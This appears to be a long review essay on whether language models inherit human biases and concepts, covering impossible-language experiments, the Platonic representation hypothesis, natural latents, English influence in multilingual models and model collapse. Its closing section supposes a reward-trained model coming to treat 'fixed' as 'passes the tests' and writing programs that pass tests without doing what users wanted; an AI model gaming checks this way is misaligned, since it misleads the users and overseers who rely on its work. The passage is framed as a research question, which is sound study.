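Futrell and Mahowald reject the view that a child chooses from a limited set of grammars by flipping a few mental switches, but they do not conclude that humans lack innate biases. A large network can represent an enormous range of rules, but it is biased towards some of them. These biases come from several sources, and many are useful for tasks besides language. Innate human biases could also favour some rules without excluding others, and be useful beyond language.

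Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, want to use the networks' failures as well as their successes. It would be unethical to raise a child on an impossible language, so they propose a cycle of experiments with models:

1. Collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages.
2. Train models on matched pairs.
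3. Identify the models' biases and state exactly how each might correspond to something in human cognition.
4. Change the models so that they separate the two kinds of language better, and test them again.

Many current models have almost perfect memory for long stretches of text. Kallini and Potts suggest that weakening that memory might strengthen the models' preference for locality and make them more like people. They eventually hope to use models as evidence about languages whose status is uncertain. By then, researchers would have adjusted the models to fit the known cases, so success on those cases would prove little, and the models would have to predict new ones correctly.

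Hunter (2025) objects that Kallini and colleagues do not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. The English-like verb marker, for instance, always comes straight after the verb, so a network could place it without recognising any phrases. A harder test would compare a marker that comes four words after the verb with one that comes at the end of the verb's phrase. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, agree that models could help test theories in which learners have few biases specific to language, but call the help so far "quite limited".

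### Learning from a child's share of text

A network might also do without human biases if text contains enough evidence to make up for them. Chomsky denied that children hear enough to learn how to form questions like the zebra one, and linguists call this kind of shortage the poverty of the stimulus. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested that case and three others:

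- **Questions:** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" is grammatical, but moving "did" to the front instead of "will" is not.
- **Islands:** English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- **Binding:** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the last word has to match the girl, so "himself" would be wrong.
- **Wanna:** "When do you wanna laugh?" is acceptable, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

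The researchers trained models on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what children hear by age five, after removing the rare sentences that directly support the correct rules. They also trained models on 100 million words with those sentences included. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability; guessing would score 50%. The last column is for a simple model that predicts each word from the four before it.

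| Rule | Transformer, 10 million words | Transformer, 50 million | Transformer, 100 million | Simple model, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 56% | 54% | 52% | 57% |
| Islands | 68% | 72% | 82% | 61% |
| Binding | 53% | 65% | 73% | 43% |
| Wanna | 78% | 85% | 92% | 75% |

The transformers scored above chance on all four rules after training on only 10 million words. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that such rules can be learned without innate syntax, although children learn most of them from less input. The binding results support this best, because the transformers improved with more text while the simple model scored below chance.

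The other results are less convincing. The simple model scored 75% on "wanna", so a network could do well there by learning which words tend to occur together. The transformers scored barely above chance on questions, the case that started the debate, and did not improve with more text.

Training on much more text does help. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text scored 79% on questions, and GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every type of sentence in the benchmark. A network can therefore learn the rule without innate human biases, but this does not show that a child could learn it the same way from far less language.

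The researchers also tried giving small networks extra biases. They trained some on artificial nested patterns first, guided others with the grammatical structure of sentences, and made others focus on recent words early in training. These biases improved general grammatical ability but did not consistently help with the four rules. The focus on recent words resembles the weaker memory that Kallini and Potts propose, so weakening a network's memory may not be enough to make it learn as children do.

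### Models that already know English

Most of these experiments started with untrained networks, so they can't show whether networks learn a bias against impossible languages from human text. Jia and colleagues came closer to testing this by taking Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which had already been trained on trillions of tokens, and training them further on Kallini and colleagues' languages. The table shows how much higher perplexity was for each impossible language than for its English-like counterpart.

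| Impossible language | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | 84% | 92% | 34% | 39% |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Odd-numbered tokens first | 30% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| Reversed after a marker | 10% | 7% | 6% | 3% |
| Verb marker four words later | 33% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

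Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on word order, which lets them master impossible languages as long as the meaning is recoverable. But size can't be the only reason, because the smallest Qwen model had smaller gaps than a Llama model with six times as many weights. The two families also differ in their training text and in how they divide words into tokens.

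If human text had given these models a strong bias against reversal or counting, they should have learned languages that use those operations much less well than English. Their extensive earlier training on English should have widened the gap, yet the largest Qwen model showed almost none. It might have learned to convert the altered sentences back into English, but a strong bias should have made that difficult too.

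Overall perplexity is a poor measure of how well a network learns a single marker, so it could still miss a weaker bias. Researchers could look for one by comparing how untrained and text-trained networks learn the marker's position. Reversal and counting are better tests for inherited bias than locality, because networks are already biased towards locality before they are trained on any human text.

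## Is language the source, or the world it describes?

Networks don't get their bias towards locality from human text, and their human-like concepts might not come from it either. A model trained on text may group dogs with wolves and cups with mugs, as people do, without having learned those groups from the way people talk. There are at least three explanations for why the model's groups match people's, and each predicts something different for a system that never reads human text.

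| Source of human-like concepts | Prediction for a system trained without human text |
|---|---|
| Language, which stores categories that people worked out over generations | It lacks many human concepts, especially those that people had to invent, such as exact numbers |
| The world, which people and models both learn about | It finds the human concepts for whatever parts of the world it observes |
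| Compression, because a learner with limited capacity has to treat some different things alike | It forms human-like categories if its limits resemble human ones |

All three could be partly right. "Dog" may come mostly from the world and "seven" mostly from language. The world and compression are also hard to separate, since the gaps in Perfors and Navarro's chains shaped vocabularies only because people had to group the squares.

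### Why text may be easier to reason with

The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 192 bits on a computer, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a video call, takes up about 12 million. *Language and Thought* (Rothschild, 2025) uses this comparison to explain why language models can reason about so many subjects.

The video shows the thief's coat and the colour of the bicycle, but these details hardly affect what happens next. A network that predicts video has to process all this detail and learn that the theft matters, whereas a network that predicts text starts with descriptions in which people have already picked out what they care about. Rothschild concludes that language makes general inference tractable, meaning that a computer can do it with the data and processing power available. Other compact notations, such as chess notation, describe only a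 narrow subject.

Rothschild doesn't attribute every human concept to language. Infants and animals reason about objects, agents and causes without words, so language must partly reflect those concepts rather than create them. People also seem to grasp quantities below four without number words.

His argument depends on the claim that only AI systems with extensive language training reason well across many subjects. He says a network with no language training would refute this claim if it could continue videos in ways that require reasoning about causes, people and numbers, or learn new games as quickly as people do.

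The leading general-purpose models of late 2026 all learn from enormous amounts of human text. They have become much better at unfamiliar games, which is consistent with Rothschild's claim because that claim concerns systems without language. No system trained without language has shown a comparable range of abilities.

Rothschild got one detail wrong when he wrote in mid-2025 that no network learns intuitive physics just from video. Earlier that year, Quentin Garrido and colleagues had reported that V-JEPA, a network that Meta trained to fill in missing parts of videos, had learned some. Its predictions were further off when objects behaved impossibly, for example by vanishing, than when they behaved normally. V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the missing part instead of every pixel. This also weakens the comparison of file sizes, because a network that takes in 12 million bits doesn't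 have to predict them all. Still, expecting objects to persist requires much less than understanding theft does.

Nobody has built a general reasoner without language, but this is also weaker evidence than it looks. A company that wants a capable model has no reason to leave text out, so hardly anyone has an incentive to test the claim by building a system without it. Rothschild replies that developers have worked hard on video prediction and game playing. But those developers mostly wanted good videos and good play, and they could add language whenever it helped.

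### Pictures with and without captions

Image models allow a smaller test, because developers train some on pictures alone and others on pictures with captions. Lupyan and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wang and colleagues in which adding language made networks' visual representations match people's much more closely. The language explanation predicts this, since captions show a network which differences people name.

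However, models trained with captions may also have learned from different pictures than models trained without them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 finding by Conwell and colleagues that training data has a large effect on how closely a network matches the brain. Shen, Zhao and colleagues compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with the brain activity of four people looking at photographs. Better-performing models tended to match the brain more closely, so captions might help partly by making a model more capable. To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need to train the same network on the same pictures with and without captions.

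### One reality behind pictures and sentences

Huh and colleagues argue that the source is the world. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks trained with different objectives, datasets and kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This model would represent the joint distribution of the events that produce the data, or roughly how likely those events are to happen together. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things; in the hypothesis, pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows.

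They prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose that each event produces one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share either. Two pictures then occur close together exactly as often as the matching sentences do. Some networks learn by telling observations that occurred close together from random pairs. The best solution for such a network makes the similarity of two vectors equal, apart from a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

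PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each. If rain and umbrellas each occur 10% of the time and are independent, they will occur together 1% of the time. If they instead occur together 8% of the time, their PMI is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. A network trained only on pictures and one trained only on sentences will both learn this value.

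Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect something similar from real networks. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend toward simple solutions. The third reason is part of the compression explanation. If networks converge because they all simplify in the same way, they could converge on something that isn't a feature of the world.

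Huh and colleagues measured agreement between vision and language models by giving 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and their captions to the language models. They then checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten on average. Random neighbours would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 reflects weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

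Their study of colour more directly supports the view that the world is the source. They counted how often colours occur together in photographs and, without using any text, recovered roughly the layout of human colour perception.

Real pictures and sentences don't match one to one. No description conveys everything about a solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could express a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues accept that image and text models can therefore agree only to the extent that the two kinds of data share information.

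### How far image and text models agree

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that several measures give larger networks higher scores even when the vectors are random. They corrected for this by mismatching images and captions to find the scores that arise by chance. After the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of the overall arrangement of vectors, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. They conclude that models are converging only on which things are neighbours, which they call the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

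*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow. The researchers joined all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which items the links connected. These links also matched more closely between more capable models, even though some links span large gaps. The lengths of the links matched much less closely.

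Agreement between vision and language models also depends on the size of the collection searched for neighbours. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched up to 15 million images and captions, so the vision model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model could find a caption about the same make of car. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger searches.

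Longer captions closed only part of the gap. Agreement stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words, even though the captions went up to 500, so missing detail can't be the whole explanation. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among newer language models, those with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models. Image and text models apparently share broad categories but organise the details differently.

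Even so, the broad agreement is strong enough to line up the two kinds of model without any matched examples. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) did this in three steps.

1. Sort the image vectors into 30 clusters, and the text vectors into another 30.
2. Pair the clusters so that the similarities among the image clusters match those among the text clusters as closely as possible.
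3. Rotate one set of vectors onto the other, and keep adjusting the pairs and the rotation to fit each other.

Afterwards, on average, about 15% of the candidates were closer to an item than its true match was. Chance would give 50%, and CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, gets 0.06%. The method also sorted pictures into ten named categories with 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, although it used no labelled pictures.

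Schnaus and colleagues show that the match doesn't depend on training the image model with captions, but it could still depend on what people choose to photograph. People take most photographs and tend to photograph things they also find worth naming, so a network trained on pictures learns from scenes that humans selected. Data from a bat's sonar, or from cameras pointed in random directions, would better test whether the match comes from the world itself.

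Similar vectors also leave it unclear what a model represents. Suppose a pattern in a network appears for dogs and also for foxes at dusk. It could represent dogs and appear for the foxes by mistake, or it could correctly represent anything that is either a dog or a fox at dusk. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the statistical methods behind the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging towards.

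The answer may depend on what is being described. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), agreement between image and text models was up to twice as high for images that different vision models represented similarly. Some parts of the world may lend themselves to a single description more than others do.

### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

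The researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is more specific about which concepts learners should share. Wentworth proposes that most systems affect distant things only through a small amount of information, that the summaries of this information are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts. For example, a gas contains countless molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure.

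Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove part of what this hypothesis needs. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each person's variable has to account for everything the two observations have in common. Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers if hers meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** Once Alice knows the variable, X₁ gives her no further information about X₂.
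- **Redundancy:** Alice can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature of the gas is a natural latent. The temperature can be worked out from either part, so the parts have it in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine the temperature.

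Without redundancy, Alice has no guarantee that Bob can work out her variable from his. Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for whatever it shares with X₂. He could then work out Alice's variable only if X₁ alone is enough. The same goes for X₂. Wentworth and Lorell also show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

Many concepts may not come close to meeting the mediation and redundancy conditions. Any page of a novel reveals what language it is in, but two pages also share a plot, which a single page may not reveal. A variable that includes the plot therefore fails redundancy, while one that leaves it out fails mediation.

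The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob predict the same observations equally well. A model trained on text and one trained on video predict different observations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they share concepts. Even if Bob's variable determines the temperature, he may never use temperature as a concept. He could instead track every molecule and generalise quite differently from Alice.

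A theorem about text has a similar limit. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate text. It proves that, under certain conditions, if a network predicts the next token well, simple arithmetic on its vectors approximately recovers the probability of each combination of concepts. This supports premise 3, but it applies equally well whether writers found the concepts in the world or inherited them from their language.

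*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker alternative to Wentworth's view. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they faced similar pressures. Minds may arrive at the same abstractions for the same reason, but a change of architecture or training could undo the similarity. On this view, a system that never reads human text will share human concepts to the extent that its surroundings and tasks resemble ours.

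### Codes that networks invent

Researchers can avoid human text entirely by letting a speaker network and a listener network invent their own signals, as in the colour-naming game. In the experiments below, each signal is a string of symbols.

In 2019, Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether such networks would give common meanings short signals, as human languages do. Instead, the networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest signals. Long signals were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker was not penalised for length. When the researchers added a length penalty, frequent inputs began to get shorter signals.

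Mathieu Rita, Chaabouni and Emmanuel Dupoux achieved signals of nearly optimal length in 2020 by changing both networks. They made the speaker increasingly "lazy", penalizing long signals more as communication improved, and the listener "impatient", training it to guess the input as early as possible.

Networks can therefore develop this human pattern without human text, but only under something like the pressures on human speakers and listeners. This fits the compression explanation and shows how much the outcome depends on the limits a system faces. Carlsson and colleagues' colour agents likewise needed both learning and communication to stay within the human range.

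However, findings about signal length don't show whether networks learn human concepts. In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni examined what networks represented when they sent signals about photographs of objects. The speaker and listener came to represent the pictures in almost the same way, but their representations didn't capture what kinds of object the pictures showed. The networks could even communicate about random noise. Two learners can therefore agree with each other without finding the human categories, even when they are shown everyday objects such as dogs and cups.

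Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that these networks had only one task, telling two pictures apart, which may require only detecting a difference in brightness. A system that also had to predict which animals bark would need to know about dogs. Huh and colleagues explicitly limit their argument to systems that do well at many tasks. The experiments still refute the simpler idea that any learner exposed to the world and under pressure to communicate will end up with human concepts.

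### What depends on the answer for AI alignment

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is easier if a system understands what people mean by words such as "harm" and "consent". If those concepts come from the world, any sufficiently capable learner should acquire them, even one that learns mainly from video or from practice in simulations. If they come from language, a system could lack them if its developers replace human text with other training data. If they come from compression, a system with far more memory than a person might group things into different concepts because it has less need to simplify.

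The concepts that matter most here are probably not the ones image and text models agree on. Photographs contain plenty of evidence about what a car is, but consent depends on what people want, say and expect of each other. A system that deals with people could still learn something about consent without reading any text, because people react badly when someone ignores their wishes. But it might instead learn what people will put up with. Someone who stays silent out of fear puts up with something without consenting to it, and people often need words to explain the difference.

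## Whose biases the text carries, and what machine-written text adds

What a model learns from text depends on who wrote it. English made up about 90% of the training text for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026, *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*), but only about one person in six speaks English (Blasi, Henrich and colleagues, 2022, *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science*). Roughly 40% of the world's approximately 7,000 languages have no developed writing system, so hardly any text exists in them. The writers are unrepresentative in other ways too. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, review evidence that models' opinions tend to resemble those of Western, liberal, high-income and highly educated men.

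Premise 2 is about human biases, but a collection like this mixes biases that all people share with ones that only English-language web writers share. A model could inherit both kinds, and no one could tell from its answers in English which was which.

### Habits of English speakers

Comparing a model with people doesn't always show whether its biases are general to humans, because psychologists have mostly studied English speakers. Blasi and colleagues collect findings that did not hold for speakers of other languages. One is the shape bias, which is well established in English-speaking children but may not arise in speakers of Tsimane, a language of Bolivia. That fits the theory that children acquire the bias from the nouns they learn. A model that extends a new word like "blick" by shape might therefore have picked up a habit of English speakers.

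English speakers also associate high-pitched sounds with high places. Speakers of Farsi and Turkish, which do not describe pitch as high or low, show no robust association. A study of 20 languages found 13 different rankings of how easily speakers put each sense into words. Only English matched, better than chance, the ranking researchers had assumed was universal, with sights easiest to describe, followed by sounds, textures, tastes and smells.

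When a model trained on English agrees with English-speaking participants, they may share a general human bias or only one specific to English speakers. Results on colour are easier to interpret because researchers can also compare models with speakers of more than a hundred other languages.

### How well word meanings match

In *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020) tested whether translations mean nearly the same thing, as they should if words simply labelled categories that everyone perceives. They compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using word vectors from each language's Wikipedia. They took the 100 nearest neighbours of a word in one language and checked whether the translations of those neighbours were similarly close to the word's own translation. In English, "beautiful" has similarities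 above 0.5 to "colourful", "love" and "delicate", but the French translations of those three words have similarities to "beau" of only 0.2 to 0.32.

The alignment of a pair of words is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions.

| Meaning | Average alignment |
|---|---|
| The best-matched words for numbers, times and relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
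| Dog | 0.37 |
| Sad | 0.32 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather | 0.12 |

Even two collections of English text matched each other with an average score of only 0.53, so the score for "dog" is fairly high. The measure is also noisy, with a correlation of just 0.33 with people's ratings of how well Dutch and English words match. But noise would not explain why meanings matched better between people with similar cultures, even after Thompson and colleagues controlled for geography and shared ancestry.

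Number words match well across languages because a base-ten system fixes how "five" relates to "ten" in any language that adopts it. Danish words such as "halvfjerds" (70), which preserve an older system of counting in twenties, match their counterparts in other languages less well. Close agreement between languages can therefore come from a shared invention rather than a shared learning bias.

Thompson and colleagues found no relation between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning matches across languages. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*. They studied 10,000 words in 35 languages, comparing each word with all the others instead of its nearest neighbours, and found that concrete meanings vary less. They also found that languages agree more about relations within a topic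 than between topics. For example, words for foods relate to each other in much the same way across languages, but languages differ in how closely those words relate to words for religion.

Lewis and colleagues examined English essays by 38,500 people with different native languages. The essays contained "semantic accents", the researchers' term for traces of the writers' first languages, though these were weaker in the better essays. English text may therefore carry some of the conceptual structure of other languages.

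More recent work uses multilingual models to compare languages. *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages. Relations among sociocultural words, a group that includes numbers, colours and times, matched better across languages than relations among words for nature and motion. All the matches were weak, with average correlations of about 0.13 and 0.08 in one model and 0.08 and 0.02 in the other. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026), by contrast, reports that words for natural phenomena were among the most consistent across languages in a translation model. Both results could reflect the models as well as the languages, because a model that handles a language poorly will give its words poor vectors, and a translation model has to represent translations similarly.

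### Do multilingual models think in English?

A model that learns many languages could keep a separate conceptual system for each, or apply the English one to all of them. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for signs of English inside models using the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state at each layer into the word it most resembles. While Llama 3.1 was writing a French sentence about a boat, the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared inside the model before the French ones. When Aya-23, which learned 23 languages, wrote in Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared for 41% of words. For Gemma 2, which learned mostly English, the figure was 71%.

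When the logit lens shows an English word, the underlying concept may still belong to no particular language. The lens can only describe an internal state with a word, and in a model trained mostly on English, the closest word may be English. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, found that two models often used the same internal features for number, tense and gender in many languages. English has little grammatical gender, so the gender feature probably comes partly from other languages. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes languages as largely separable inside models, with more overlap between similar ones.

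Mistakes are more direct evidence of English influence. Badanin and colleagues chose 100 English words with many meanings, translated them into nine languages, and asked 16 models for five meanings of each translation. "Tie" was translated into French as "cravate", which only means a necktie, but one model wrote a sentence in which someone uses a "cravate" to pull a horse's saddle. Depending on the model, between 20% and 41% of the meanings were missing from dictionaries of the target language, and about 70% of these were in English dictionaries. The task encouraged mistakes, since some of the words don't have five meanings, but the results still show that models often gave English meanings when they had no more correct ones to give.

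In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) tested how Chinese and English speakers interpret "this" and "that". Two people stand at opposite ends of a table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and one in the middle. One says, for example, "Eat that plate of fruit", and the participant, playing one of the two, says what is left. When the other person said "this", Chinese speakers took it to mean the plate near that person in 86% of their answers, compared with 63% for English speakers, who more often judged from their own position.

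Five models from 2025 often answered that all the fruit was left, although someone had just eaten a plateful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models showed no cultural differences and reasoned in an English way, but their data are less clear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave quite different answers in English and Chinese, though the differences were unlike those between the human groups. GPT-5.1 interpreted "this" from the other person's viewpoint in 60% of its English answers and 70% of its Chinese ones. The human groups differed in the same direction, but GPT-5.1's difference was only five answers out of 50.

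Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of a language, because they also differ in many other ways. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) therefore trained 40 small models for *Double Trouble*, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They compared where the models placed 1,000 English concepts on 50 scales, such as "wedding dress" on a scale from red to white. Adding a language moved the English concepts further than retraining an English-only model from a different random start did.

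The difference remained when both models saw the same amount of English and when both had the same total amount of training, but no comparison could match both at once. The amount of training alone would not explain why some concepts moved in opposite directions depending on the second language, though the twelve published examples of this were selected. The second language also made up half of each bilingual model's training, a far larger share than most languages get in a commercial model.

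These experiments mostly concern inherited content. *UNVEILING* (2025) comes closer to inherited bias, because it gave models puzzles that required working out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. Models did better when the language shared more features with English. Most fully solved a puzzle about Mapudungan, which orders adjectives and nouns as English does. On a similar puzzle about Mixtepec Zapotec, which uses the opposite order, none got more than 30% of the questions right. The two puzzles may differ in other ways, but a learner would acquire a preference for English-like rules from mostly English text. That preference would be an inherited bias, though not one that all humans share.

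English also influences text in other languages. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) cites evidence that machine translation produced a substantial share of multilingual web content, and that these translations follow the grammar of the original more closely than human translations do. A model trained on such translations from English therefore learns the other language with some English structure mixed in.

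### When models learn from models

Models have joined the transmission chain by translating text and by writing articles, emails and code, some of which becomes training text for later models. The convergence theorem implies that if this continues without human text, the language gradually loses its connection to the text that started the chain and comes to reflect the models' prior. Researchers call the accompanying loss of quality and variety model collapse.

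Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) treat this process as iterated learning in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on 50,000 passages of human text and had it write 50,000 new ones, which became the training text for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. Each generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, so every learner had the same prior, as the theorem requires. That prior came largely from the enormous amount of human text the original model had already learned from.

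The language became more regular. In a set of 200 English verbs, half of them irregular, the share of regular forms rose from 62% to 87%. German and Turkish also became more regular. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived all ten generations. Rare constructions such as rhetorical questions tended to disappear earlier than simple sentences. The rarest quarter of constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

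Some of this drift came from how the models generated text. Their settings favoured likely words, so they chose the most probable word more often than they would have by sampling words in proportion to their probability. Regular forms reached 81% with a setting that favoured likely words less, and 92% with one that favoured them more.

Guo and colleagues also report that word frequencies narrowed, but their figures suggest the opposite. They describe the frequency of the word at rank r as proportional to r^−α, and α fell from 1.07 to 0.82. By that formula, the hundredth most common word rises from 0.7% to 2.3% of the top word's frequency, so the distribution becomes more even. The loss of constructions is better evidence of narrowing.

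The pattern of losses resembles human learning. In 2016, Emily Morgan and Roger Levy published a curve describing how people regularise rare and common expressions, and it explained 94% of the variation in the models' losses. But Guo and colleagues fitted the models' results to published data and did not run new chains with people. A network could also turn "wrung" into "wringed" just by extending the majority pattern in English.

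### Fresh text and the need to be understood

Real training collections also contain new human text, which pulls the language back. Suppose people use a certain construction at 10% of the opportunities, and each generation of models drops a fifth of the uses in its training text. If all the training text comes from the previous generation of models, the construction falls to about 1% after ten generations and eventually vanishes. If a share m of each generation's training text is fresh human writing, the construction settles at

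m h / [1 − (1 − m)(1 − k)]

where h is how often people use it and k is the fraction that models drop. With half the text from people, the construction settles at 8.3%, and with a tenth from people, at 3.6%. Human text stops the decline in this example but does not fully reverse it.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models collapse when trained on a mix of original data and model output. Guo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who avoided collapse by adding model output to the original data instead of replacing it. They also cite a 2025 finding by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that even a small share of synthetic data can cause strong collapse. Part of the disagreement is about terms, since Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse.

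The need to be understood could also counteract the drift, as it did when pairs of people used the languages they had learned. To simulate that need, Guo and colleagues used a larger model to score each passage on whether the model could answer questions from it, whether it was free of contradictions and whether it could be summarised accurately. They passed only the highest-scoring 70% to the next generation, or a random 70% in another condition.

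| | Human text at the start | Generation 10, all passages kept | Generation 10, random 70% kept | Generation 10, best 70% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular verb forms | 62% | 87% | 86% | 71% |
| Match between meaning and grammar | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy in interpreting new kinds of sentence | 34% | 21% | 23% | 41% |

The second row measures how far sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammar. Without selection, this match first rose to 0.47 and then fell. Guo and colleagues argue that simple decay would only have made it fall, and that the early rise came from the same pressure towards simplicity that acts on human chains. But when they started with text that was already completely regular, the match rose only from 0.52 to 0.54.

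Selecting useful passages clearly worked better than discarding passages at random. But the judge was another model, and the setup didn't require it to reply or seek clarification. Text that one model can use easily may lack things that human readers value, such as rhetorical questions.

### How models change human writing

Fresh human text protects a language only if people don't start to write like models. After chatbots became available, words such as "delve" and "crucial" suddenly became more common in the abstracts of biomedical papers. Vanmassenhove cites a 2024 study by Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, who found that these changes in vocabulary were larger than those caused by the pandemic. The increase could mean that researchers picked up the words from models, or that they let models write or edit their abstracts. Unscripted speech would be a better test of whether people are learning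 from models, since no model edits it.

According to Sourati and colleagues, when models polished people's posts, news articles, abstracts and personal essays, the complexity of the writing became more uniform, and it became harder to infer an author's age, gender, personality or politics. They also cite evidence that models affect the style of people who only engage with AI-written text. This influence matters more for the transmission chain, because these people would pass on the models' biases even when they write without help.

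A handful of models now produce text for a great many people, so one model's biases can reach far more learners than any human teacher's. The same model may also serve speakers of many languages. If its output is biased toward English meanings or English-like structures, it could make those languages more alike, and later researchers could mistake the resemblance for evidence of a universal human bias.

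### Training for success

Developers also train models by reward, scoring their answers instead of having them match existing text. The score may reflect people's preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Sourati and colleagues report that reward training has made models' style and expression less varied. However, a model could write more uniformly and still group animals and furniture as people do.

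Chater and Christiansen's distinction between matching other people and learning about nature suggests why concepts might change too. Training a model to predict text rewards it for doing what people would do, while training it on whether its programs run rewards whatever works, whether or not a person would have thought of it.

Many forms of reward training also penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer y is

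P(y) ∝ P₀(y) × exp(R(y) / b)

where P₀(y) is its probability before reward training, R(y) is its reward, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier model thus acts much like a prior. Suppose it sorts a problem into human categories 80% of the time and into unfamiliar ones 20% of the time. If both ways earn the same reward, the split stays the same. If the unfamiliar categories earn one point more and b is 0.5, the model will use them about 65% of the time. Inherited concepts should therefore survive where they work as well as the alternatives, and weaken where something else works better.

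Two studies from 2026 offer indirect evidence on how reward affects a large language model's concepts. Chlapanis and colleagues found that finished chatbots were somewhat less human-like than models with only pretraining, but the chatbots had been through several kinds of later training, so the difference may not be due to reward. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues found that reward made colour categories irregular, but their result is for small networks.

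The change might also be hard to notice in conversation. A model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests could come to use "fixed" to mean "passes the tests", yet still give the ordinary definition when asked. Researchers could check for this by having the model judge new cases before and after reward training, including programs that pass every test but don't do what the user wanted.
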